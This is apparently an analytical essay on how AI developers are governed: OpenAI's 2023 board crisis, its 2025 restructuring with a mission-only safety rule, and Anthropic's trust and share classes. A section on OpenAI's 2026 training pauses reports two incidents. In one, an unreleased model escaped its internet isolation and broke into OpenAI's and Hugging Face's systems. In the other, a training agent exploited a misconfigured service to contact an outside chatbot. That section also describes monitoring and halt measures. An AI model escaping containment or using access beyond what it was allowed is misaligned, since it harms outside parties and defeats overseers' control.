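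Sutskever described the preparations for Altman's dismissal under oath in October 2025, in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He had considered replacing Altman for at least a year but thought it impossible while most of the board was obviously friendly to Altman. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Many of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever did not show Altman the memo because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

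On Friday 17 November, the four directors removed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. The announcement gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his position as chair and resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft learned of the decision about a minute before the public did.

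By Saturday, investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival whose founders had left OpenAI. Sutskever testified that Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He said that he was very unhappy about the idea and that Toner seemed the most supportive of it. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly. Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered a later trial live for The Verge, report that Toner said the merger was worth considering among a set of difficult options.

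On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch.

On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated both men and then resigned. Microsoft had assured the staff it had jobs for all of them. Sutskever also signed, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

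Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, would chair a new board whose other members would be Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, which Altman rejoined the following March.

### Destroying the company for the mission

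In their letter, the employees accused the board of telling OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission" (*OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*). Sutskever attributed the remark to Toner in his deposition. The executives had told the board that OpenAI would not survive without Altman, and that the company's destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent, and Sutskever recalled that she put it even more directly.

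Her answer was a defensible reading of the Charter. OpenAI had promised to help a rival under some conditions, and in its 2019 announcement it accepted that a merger for the sake of safety might leave investors with nothing. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Brockman, who had once said that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Sutskever agreed that destroying the company could serve the mission in extreme circumstances, but he was sure that these were not among them.

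He was probably right. If OpenAI had collapsed that week, most of its staff would have gone to Microsoft and continued much the same work, but without a nonprofit board or a Charter governing them. That would not have made the public any safer. The company's end would have served the mission only if it slowed dangerous work or moved it to a more careful developer. A merger with Anthropic might have moved the work, but only if the researchers had been willing to go too, and nearly all of them wanted to follow Altman.

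### Safety or honesty

Toner wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2023) that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". She was denying, almost immediately, what many people assumed in 2023, that the board had acted out of fear of OpenAI's technology.

The outside review supports her. Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the old board did not act out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the board had described its reasons accurately. Fortune (2024) reported that WilmerHale also found that the board had broad discretion to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate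 removal".

OpenAI published only a summary of this review, and the directors who commissioned it had their seats because the old board was defeated. Shivon Zilis, a former director, later testified that she was troubled by how little the public had learned from the review. Sutskever, however, said he had no reason to doubt that Taylor and Summers were independent. The finding about safety also matches what Toner had written three months earlier, when she had every reason to mention any dangerous product.

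The argument that the board dismissed Altman over safety rests mainly on what he allegedly concealed. In May 2024, Toner said he had withheld information from the board for years, misrepresented events and sometimes lied (Fortune, 2024). The directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. That same month, the new directors rejected a claim by former directors that safety concerns had made the dismissal necessary, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024).

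More evidence about the dismissal came out in 2026, when Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competing AI business, took OpenAI to trial for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission. The jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers argued that he had sued too late (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). Toner testified that no single event had led to the dismissal and described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026).

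McCauley's testimony links this pattern most clearly to safety. She said the directors had real doubts about whether they could believe their chief executive, at a time when the stakes for AI safety were "going to get a lot higher" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), Toner explained that this mattered for AI in particular because there was no clear-cut way to test a model for safety, work she compared to alchemy. She also thought OpenAI's internal safety board had become only "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

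Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released a model called GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom the lawyers had hired as an expert, said that a board should not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Sutskever had raised the matter in his memo based on what Murati told him, and he admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed one.

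Altman denied the broader charge. He spoke of misunderstandings and said "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). But Murati, who had wanted him back in 2023, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

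A less flattering explanation is that the directors were in a power struggle. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to obviously inappropriate for a director, and at one point he supported her removal. Fan and Nguyen also note that Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and to a funder in that movement with links to Anthropic. These ties may have affected how the two directors saw OpenAI, but they do not explain why Sutskever, who opposed the merger with Anthropic, had wanted Altman gone for at least a year.

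The evidence best supports the view that the dismissal was a decision about trust that also mattered for safety. The directors concluded that they could not rely on the chief executive to tell them about a dangerous model, though they had not found one and tried to stop it. A board that meets a few times a year cannot use its power to stop a model if the chief executive controls what it knows. An ordinary board would also have good reason to dismiss a chief executive it could not believe, so the episode does not show how OpenAI's directors would have weighed safety against profit.

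### What the directors did not control

The three independent directors gave way because they would have been left in charge of a company with almost no employees. They still had legal control. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, so the three kept their majority after Sutskever changed sides. Microsoft could not outvote them, and OpenAI had no shareholders with the power to remove them.

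Much of OpenAI's value lay in its researchers, who could all leave within days. A foundation that owns a brewery has much less of this problem, because the brewery and its brands remain when managers resign. OpenAI's employees also had money at stake. Three months later, a deal valued the company at $80 billion or more. Some employees were surely loyal to Altman or believed the board was harming the mission, and their signatures do not show which motive mattered most.

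Microsoft's offer made the threat much more credible. Employees who resign in protest normally risk being among the few who do, and have to find new jobs alone. Microsoft offered to take everyone together. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he "just wanted to make sure we could hang onto the band". Microsoft also already had the computers the employees needed.

OpenAI's models also ran on computing power that Microsoft supplied. When Altman was dismissed, OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion that Microsoft had committed that year, according to a news report that Fan and Nguyen cite. Nadella reassured the public that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". He later explained that he meant Microsoft's computing power, its own AI products and its access to OpenAI's models. Zilis found the remark terrifying, because OpenAI had fought to avoid that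 kind of control.

The Charter's principle of technical leadership helped make the board dependent on an investor whose interests it might have to oppose. The Charter required OpenAI to stay at the cutting edge, which the company could not do without outside money. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers used testimony from McCauley and Murati at the trial to show that leaders had thought huge investment necessary. But Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the computing power needed for commercial products was not necessarily needed for the mission.

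The directors also needlessly weakened their own position. They decided without hearing from Altman or Brockman, and Sutskever did not check Murati's claims with the other people he named in his memo. Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Murati, whose evidence had helped start it, said the board had not followed a process anyone could trust. WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company.

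A better-prepared board might have kept more of the staff, especially if it could show them a serious fault in a model. KPN's foundation also acted suddenly, but it had stated its concerns publicly two weeks earlier, and it did not need KPN's employees to do anything differently. OpenAI's directors asked staff to keep working under a new leader without telling them what the previous one had done. But the letter's signatories also rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe, so even a well-explained halt might have met strong resistance.

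Fried and Reiter consider the affair a failure for both investors and the mission. The harm to investors did not last, and by May 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion. The setback for the mission looks more lasting, because the board lost two directors who had pressed for closer oversight. Campbell testified that their successors lacked the same safety experience. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had dissolved her team and another team that worked on keeping AI under human control.

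The dismissal also made any future order to halt a model harder to enforce. Directors need the chief executive to carry out such an order, and their main sanction against a refusal is dismissal. After November 2023, Altman had good reason to think that OpenAI's staff and its largest investor could reverse a dismissal within a week.

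## OpenAI since 2025: directors told to ignore profit on safety

In 2024, about a year after its board failed to remove Altman, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of its business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and the restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025 left the nonprofit in control. It also required the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. None of the foundations described so far has such a rule. In 2026, OpenAI repeatedly paused the training of its most capable models, which gives some idea of how it makes such decisions.

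### The foundation's shares

OpenAI renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation and turned the business into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Unlike the capped-profit company it replaced, OpenAI Group can issue ordinary shares. Fortune (2025) reported that this seemed critical for raising the billions of dollars that new models and data centres would need.

The foundation received 26% of the company, a stake that The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake* valued at about $130 billion. At the company's May 2026 valuation, a 26% stake would be worth about $220 billion, though new shares issued in the meantime may have reduced the foundation's percentage.

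Under the old structure, the nonprofit had a claim to everything above the investors' caps. It now owns about a quarter of the company instead. The nonprofit gains if OpenAI is moderately successful, because investors might never have reached their caps. If OpenAI becomes enormously valuable, the nonprofit gives up most of what it would have received. It also holds a warrant for more shares if OpenAI reaches a certain valuation, but Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* points out that OpenAI did not say how many.

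The foundation's power over directors comes from a separate class of shares, called Class N, not from its 26% stake. According to California Attorney General (2025), a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, these shares give the foundation the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. The foundation can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not describe that power as exclusive, so other shareholders may have a say in removals too. The foundation would still choose the replacements.

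OpenAI Group needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission or to sell the company or its material assets. It also needs approval to create new shares with the right to vote on directors, except for some Class B shares.

These rights last only as long as the foundation holds its Class N shares, and its board can give them up. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has much less freedom, because it needs the Danish authority's consent to surrender majority control. OpenAI's foundation must tell California at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control, but it does not need the state's permission.

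### What the mission-only rule forbids

Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must balance its mission against stockholders' interests, but OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" on such issues. The rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, so managers cannot drop it as they might an internal policy.

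Suppose OpenAI's safety staff want to delay a model by three months to fix a fault, and the delay would cost $2 billion in sales. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the $2 billion against the risk to the public, but OpenAI's directors are not allowed to count the money as a loss to shareholders. They could still release the model on time if they thought the fault was harmless.

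However, directors can still consider the money as a means of achieving the mission. A director could cite the Charter's principle of technical leadership and argue that without the $2 billion, OpenAI would fall behind a less careful rival. The rule allows this argument because it is about the mission. A judge would find it very hard to tell whether the director was thinking of humanity or of the share price.

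A second difficulty is that neither state's document defines a safety or security issue. Halting a dangerous model clearly counts, but commercial decisions, such as how much to borrow or what launch date to promise investors, determine whether the company can afford to halt one later. If directors treat these decisions as ordinary business, they may consider profit when deciding how much the company will depend on its next model, but must ignore profit if that model turns out to have a fault.

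The rule is still much stronger than a general promise to put the public first. An investor who lost money because of a halt could hardly complain that the directors had neglected shareholders, since the certificate required the directors to do so. The rule gives good legal cover to directors who want to be cautious, but is less effective at constraining those who don't.

### The committee that can halt a release

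The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most specific power to stop a release. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. A contract between the foundation and the company gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

It is less clear whether the committee can stop training. The California memorandum mentions halting the release of models, but not their development. But the committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and pausing training would be a natural way to reduce a risk. The committee probably has this power, though a company that wanted to resist could dispute this. The question became important in 2026, when OpenAI's models caused trouble during training and testing, before any release.

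The committee's chair must sit on the foundation's board and not on the company's. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, held the post at the time of the restructuring. The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the same safety information as the company's directors. This only partly solves the problem that OpenAI's directors had in 2023, because the chair would not see anything that a chief executive withheld from the company's board.

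A less prominent provision may help more. It requires the company to give the foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The committee could presumably use this access to question employees or have them test a model, rather than rely on the chief executive's account.

Both states required that within a year at least two directors of OpenAI's foundation, including the committee's chair, not serve on the board of the company it controls. All the other directors may sit on both boards indefinitely, and those who do would be supervising their own decisions. At Novo Nordisk, even having one person chair both boards caused a public argument.

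Directors who serve on both the foundation's and the company's boards must take annual training on their duties to each, so that they act for the mission and not for private interests. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so a company employee helps teach the foundation's directors how to supervise the company.

### What the states can enforce

Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She reviewed the restructuring for more than a year and hired an investment bank, Moelis, to analyse it.

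California must receive 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a significant cut in the foundation's rights over directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general may hire experts to examine such a change at the foundation's expense. Members of one of the foundation's committees must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. A court in San Francisco settles disputes.

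Advance notice gives an attorney general time to sue, as Pennsylvania's did when Hershey's trustees looked for a buyer. But California's list of events that require notice doesn't include decisions about particular models. OpenAI must tell the state before it changes the committee's authority, but not when the committee declines to use that authority. The attorney general might learn of this only at the next meeting or from the press.

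Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions that the two states obtained. It calls the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, but still "inherently contrary to OpenAI’s charitable mission". Both judgements are reasonable. The original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight, so almost any version that kept that oversight was better. Compared with the structure before 2025, the foundation gained a clearer rule on safety but lost its claim to the largest profits.

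### The Charter and the 2026 principles

Delaware and California described OpenAI's obligations under the Charter slightly differently. According to Delaware, the company will use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. In the California memorandum, the company promises to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". That wording implies that the company will use the principles, but the promise itself is only to publish them. Anyone could see whether OpenAI had taken the Charter off its website, but it would be hard to prove that the company had stopped using a principle.

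OpenAI published a new set of principles in April 2026. In its public policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) wrote that "five core principles" guided how it built AI and engaged in public policy, and it put democratisation first. The Charter has four principles, and the one on broadly distributed benefits is the closest to democratisation.

The new principles have not formally replaced the Charter in OpenAI's commitments to the states, and OpenAI can end the California memorandum only with the attorney general's written consent. But the Charter may matter less in practice now that OpenAI presents other principles as the guide to its work. This could weaken the Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival, because that promise depends largely on OpenAI's willingness to keep it.

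OpenAI's recent statements about slowing down also differ from that promise. In one policy statement, OpenAI supports international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman wrote for OpenAI in November 2026, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They also write that, from a commercial perspective, competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. The Charter treated competition late in AGI development mainly as a danger, and OpenAI promised to stop competing on its own initiative. A shared limit would be fairer to OpenAI and might restrain more developers, but it requires others to agree.

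### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains how the company tries to keep models under control from training to release. According to a detailed summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI cannot yet rely on models in training to behave as intended, so it isolates them from the internet and monitors what they do. It tightened these measures after two failures.

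The first happened in July, when an unreleased research model got around the controls that separated it from the internet during an internal test of hacking ability. It broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

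On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "critical" rating for the hacking ability of another model, Astra. OpenAI uses this rating for a model that can devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Under the company's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, such a model needs safeguards while still in development. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI slowed work on Astra and paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

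OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed on 18 August that the company had also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

The second failure came on 20 September, when an agent working on a search task in training exploited a misconfigured internet address service to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to check it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models and added two independent barriers.

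| Time in 2026 | Main trigger | What OpenAI paused | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Break-in at Hugging Face | Research runs with code execution or possible internet access | Varied by project |
| Announced 18 August | The break-in and Astra's possible rating | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Announced 18 August | The same | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold at the announcement |
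| 20 September to 1 October | An agent's access to an outside chatbot | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | About 11 days |

News reports differ on how the September pause began. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) puts the decision on Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) links it to the containment failure, which had shown that the upgrades after the July break-in were insufficient. OpenAI may have stopped some of the work straight away and widened the pause later, in which case both the containment failure and the publicity could have played a part.

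The pauses were costly, but OpenAI gave no amount when it wrote in August that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Despite the pauses, OpenAI continued smaller training runs in August to study how the models behaved and to test its safeguards.

The conditions for starting again were vague. In September OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which leaves the company to decide how confident it must be. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a firmer condition, that a developer should have to document its safety measures before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI describes a full safety case, meaning a structured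 argument from evidence about risk, as a goal it is still working towards.

OpenAI has also built a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In September, stopping the output took hours, although OpenAI's policy was to halt suspicious activity if staff could not rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes. The new system may be one of the year's more important changes, because legal authority to halt a model is of little use if engineers cannot do it quickly.

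### Who decided to pause

When the Delaware Department of Justice announced the restructuring, it called the Safety and Security Committee "a critical decision maker". The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the committee a less direct role. A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and the committee oversees those decisions. The November 2026 document describes the committee's role in much the same way.

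In its accounts of the August pause and a delayed release in September, OpenAI does not identify who ordered either one or mention the committee. On 28 September, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI was worried about unauthorised behaviour. The explanation came from a manager, although the committee has the power to halt such a release.

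Managers most likely made these decisions under the company's own policies, while the committee watched or advised. The committee's power, like a Dutch foundation's option, may still work without being used, because managers who expect the committee to stop a model may well prefer to stop it themselves. But Altman, the chief executive, was himself calling for a slowdown, so the pauses do not show that the committee could stop a model against his wishes.

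We also learn little about the mission-only rule from the delays. OpenAI had plenty of selfish reasons to act after its model broke into another company. It faced pressure from lawmakers and might well have faced lawsuits, and customers do not want software that does things they didn't ask for. An ordinary company might have paused too. The delays lasted weeks, and OpenAI could hope to make up the lost revenue later. The rule would face a more serious test if a profitable model harmed people in a way that was hard to trace back to OpenAI, and fixing it meant giving up the revenue for good.

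Even so, the pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop some of its most valuable work without collapsing. In November 2023, it took only days for nearly all of OpenAI's employees to threaten to leave. In 2026, researchers helped delay a model, which suggests that staff will accept a halt more readily when they can see the danger and the chief executive supports the halt.

### Musk's lawsuit and a possible listing

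Musk lost his case against OpenAI in May 2026, which left the new structure in place and removed one possible challenge to it. The verdict did not establish that OpenAI had been faithful to its mission. OpenAI had argued that Musk sued too late, and a claim can fail on that ground even if it is true.

The case was about OpenAI's turn towards profit, so it also did not settle how directors should apply the mission-only rule. Nobody has yet had to persuade a court that a particular decision was a safety issue, or that a director secretly considered shareholders' financial interests. The attorneys general remain the most likely to try. In the memorandum, California's attorney general reserved all rights and said he had relied on information from OpenAI. That could allow him to reopen the matter if the information proved false.

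On the day of the restructuring, Altman said OpenAI would probably need to go public to raise enough money for more powerful models, Transformer reported. The new ordinary shares make a listing much easier. A listing would not by itself let investors appoint directors, because that power belongs to the foundation's Class N shares.

But a listing would change the conditions in which the directors use their power. Each time OpenAI halted a model, investors' reaction would show in the share price within minutes, and employees could see what the decision had cost them. The directors would have to ignore the share price on safety issues while watching it closely when they raised money or set pay. The company would also have many more shareholders with a reason to argue that a costly decision was not really about safety.

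### The comparison with European foundations

Eldar and Ørberg, who count OpenAI as a socially oriented company only until its restructuring, think it now resembles a European enterprise foundation.

Like the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Hershey's trust, OpenAI's foundation controls the board while owning only a little over a quarter of the company. It now has a lot to lose if the business does badly. If a safety halt reduced the company's value by 10%, the foundation's original $130 billion stake would fall by $13 billion, leaving it less to give away. That could lead its directors, in good faith, to see a successful company as the best way to benefit humanity.

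The mission-only rule is the main reason to doubt the comparison. It forbids directors to consider shareholders' financial interests on safety issues. OpenAI's foundation is itself a large shareholder, so the rule, read literally, also forbids them to consider the foundation's own $13 billion loss. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has no such restriction. Unlike OpenAI's foundation, it has a duty to keep its companies going, so it would be strange for its board to ignore their finances when a drug turned out to be dangerous. It also has no committee with the right to approve the release of a medicine.

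Eldar and Ørberg are largely right about where the foundation's money comes from, but their comparison does not fit its safety duties. How closely OpenAI resembles a European foundation in practice will depend on how many decisions its directors treat as safety issues. If they apply the mission-only rule only to obvious emergencies, then for most of the year they will run the company much as Novo Nordisk's directors run theirs. If they also apply it to decisions about how quickly to train new models and how much to borrow, profit will matter far less at OpenAI than at any of the European companies.

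## Anthropic: a trust that elects directors in a listed company

Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, divides control between a trust and its founders. The trust has the right to elect most of the company's directors but no claim on its profits. The seven co-founders hold a small majority of the votes on almost everything else. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Investors who bought those shares have almost no say in how the company operates.

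Unlike the committee at OpenAI's foundation, Anthropic's trust has no general power to halt a model. Nine months before the listing, Anthropic also dropped a promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities.

### A stockholder with no stake in the profits

When Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it justified the trust by pointing to the harm a company can do to outsiders. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how it affects them, but the general public has no contract with it and so cannot demand compensation for the risks it imposes on them. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, which gives directors a strong reason to put stockholders first. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors could weigh the public's interests, but nobody could hold them to account for doing it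 badly.

Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder". It had written an early version, a Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to have outside lawyers look for weaknesses. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by some of those lawyers, describes the aim as committing the company to safety while letting it earn profits for investors.

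The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law. Its purpose, like Anthropic's, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances this purpose with the interests of stockholders and of the people it affects. This duty is weaker than OpenAI's mission-only rule, because a trustee who considered only public safety would be neglecting part of it.

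The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect directors but pays it nothing. Unlike OpenAI's foundation, it would therefore lose no money if a halt for safety reasons made the company less valuable. The same is true of the trustees who vote Patagonia's shares.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors for one-year terms. Of the first five, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, still served in October 2026. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists three other trustees: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. The fifth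 seat was empty.

None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed commentary on Anthropic's registration statement, describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of the first trustees, joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026. Experience of running institutions may still matter most, since the trustees' main task is to choose directors. But if the chief executive assured them that a model was safe, they would depend heavily on other people to judge whether to believe it.

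### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in October before selling shares to the public, sets out the following classes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Almost none | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
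| T | The trust | Elects most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The founders' Class F share was new. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders would have extra votes for the first time. Issuing more Class A stock cannot dilute those votes, because Class A shareholders together can never have more than 49.9% of the general vote. The registration statement warned buyers that they would generally be unable to affect any result "regardless of how they vote".

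The gap between votes and profits is wider at Anthropic than at most foundation-owned companies. Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. At that ratio, the seven founders together own roughly 10%. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the profits and 50.1% of the votes.

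Most of the founders must agree on how to use the Class F share. Otherwise its votes follow those of the Class A shares, and public investors would decide the matter. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so that a hostile investor could not replace all the directors at one meeting.

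### Seven seats on the board

Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains how the company fills its seven seats.

| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust alone |
| Three | Shareholders in a general vote, in which the founders have 50.1% |
| One | The trust nominates, and the board's nominating committee must consent |

The trust's majority is less secure than it sounds, because four votes carry a decision and the trust can fill only three seats by itself. It can choose the seventh director only with the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to run such a committee, but it exempts companies in which one holder controls the board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. She is the sister of the chief executive,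 Dario Amodei.

If the trust's three directors want to delay a dangerous model and the founders' three want to release it, the seventh director decides. The founders need the trust to nominate someone for that seat, but they can reject nominees until they get one they like. The trust cannot then remove that director without the committee's consent. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees may be unable to remove a majority of the board if they disagree with it.

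The trust has also been slow to use its power. According to the website Parallax, its directors first became a majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Another of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, noted on 7 October that the trust had still not replaced him. The trust had therefore gone almost five months without the majority it had the right to elect. This left the board with three directors elected by the trust and three others, and under the certificate then in force the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

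### How others can override the trust

In 2023 Anthropic called the trust an experiment, said that it is rare to get something like this right on the first try, and allowed for later changes. It expected the trustees to agree to most of them, either with the board or with the other stockholders. But it also included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

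Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* found that in an old version of the certificate, one route at first required 75% of the voting power. A year after the trust's powers fully phased in, the general threshold rose to 85%, while 75% remained the test for the founders' own voting shares.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized these provisions on safety grounds, because Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fried and Reiter, who worried more about directors having too much freedom, saw the same provisions as the best part of the design. Fried told Gioino that if investors strongly opposed a plan, he would expect the trustees and their directors to back off, because they would not want to lose their positions.

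Both arguments concerned a private company whose investors could use the override. By September 2026 the override was no longer in the certificate. loops found that the certificate allowed the trust's share to become ordinary stock only if both the trust and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders consented. loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

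The listing changed who can override the trust. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. That presumably explains the Class E shares, which give employees a vote on a few matters but no money. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes those matters as specified protections. Outside investors cannot override the trust through the general vote, because even if they all agreed, they would have 49.9%, far below the old thresholds of 75% and 85%.

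Fried's reassurance to investors is therefore out of date, because the people the trustees would be trying to restrain can now restrain them. In a dispute over a dangerous model, the founders could ask the staff to help them overrule the trust. Anthropic's employees could do this by voting, whereas OpenAI's had to threaten to resign to reverse their board's decision.

This is less alarming if Anthropic's employees care more about safety than investors do, and many of them probably joined because they care about it. They also know more about the models than any pension fund does. But many own shares that would lose value in a halt, and a vote to overrule the trust would most likely come when the founders were telling employees that the trustees had made a mistake.

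The founders can also act more quietly, by refusing the trust's nominee for the seventh seat or trying to persuade the trustees to agree to an amendment. Anthropic has planned for the Class T share ceasing to exist or passing to someone who does not share the company's mission. According to KSL, directors would then be chosen without the trust but would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

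### Who can enforce the trust agreement

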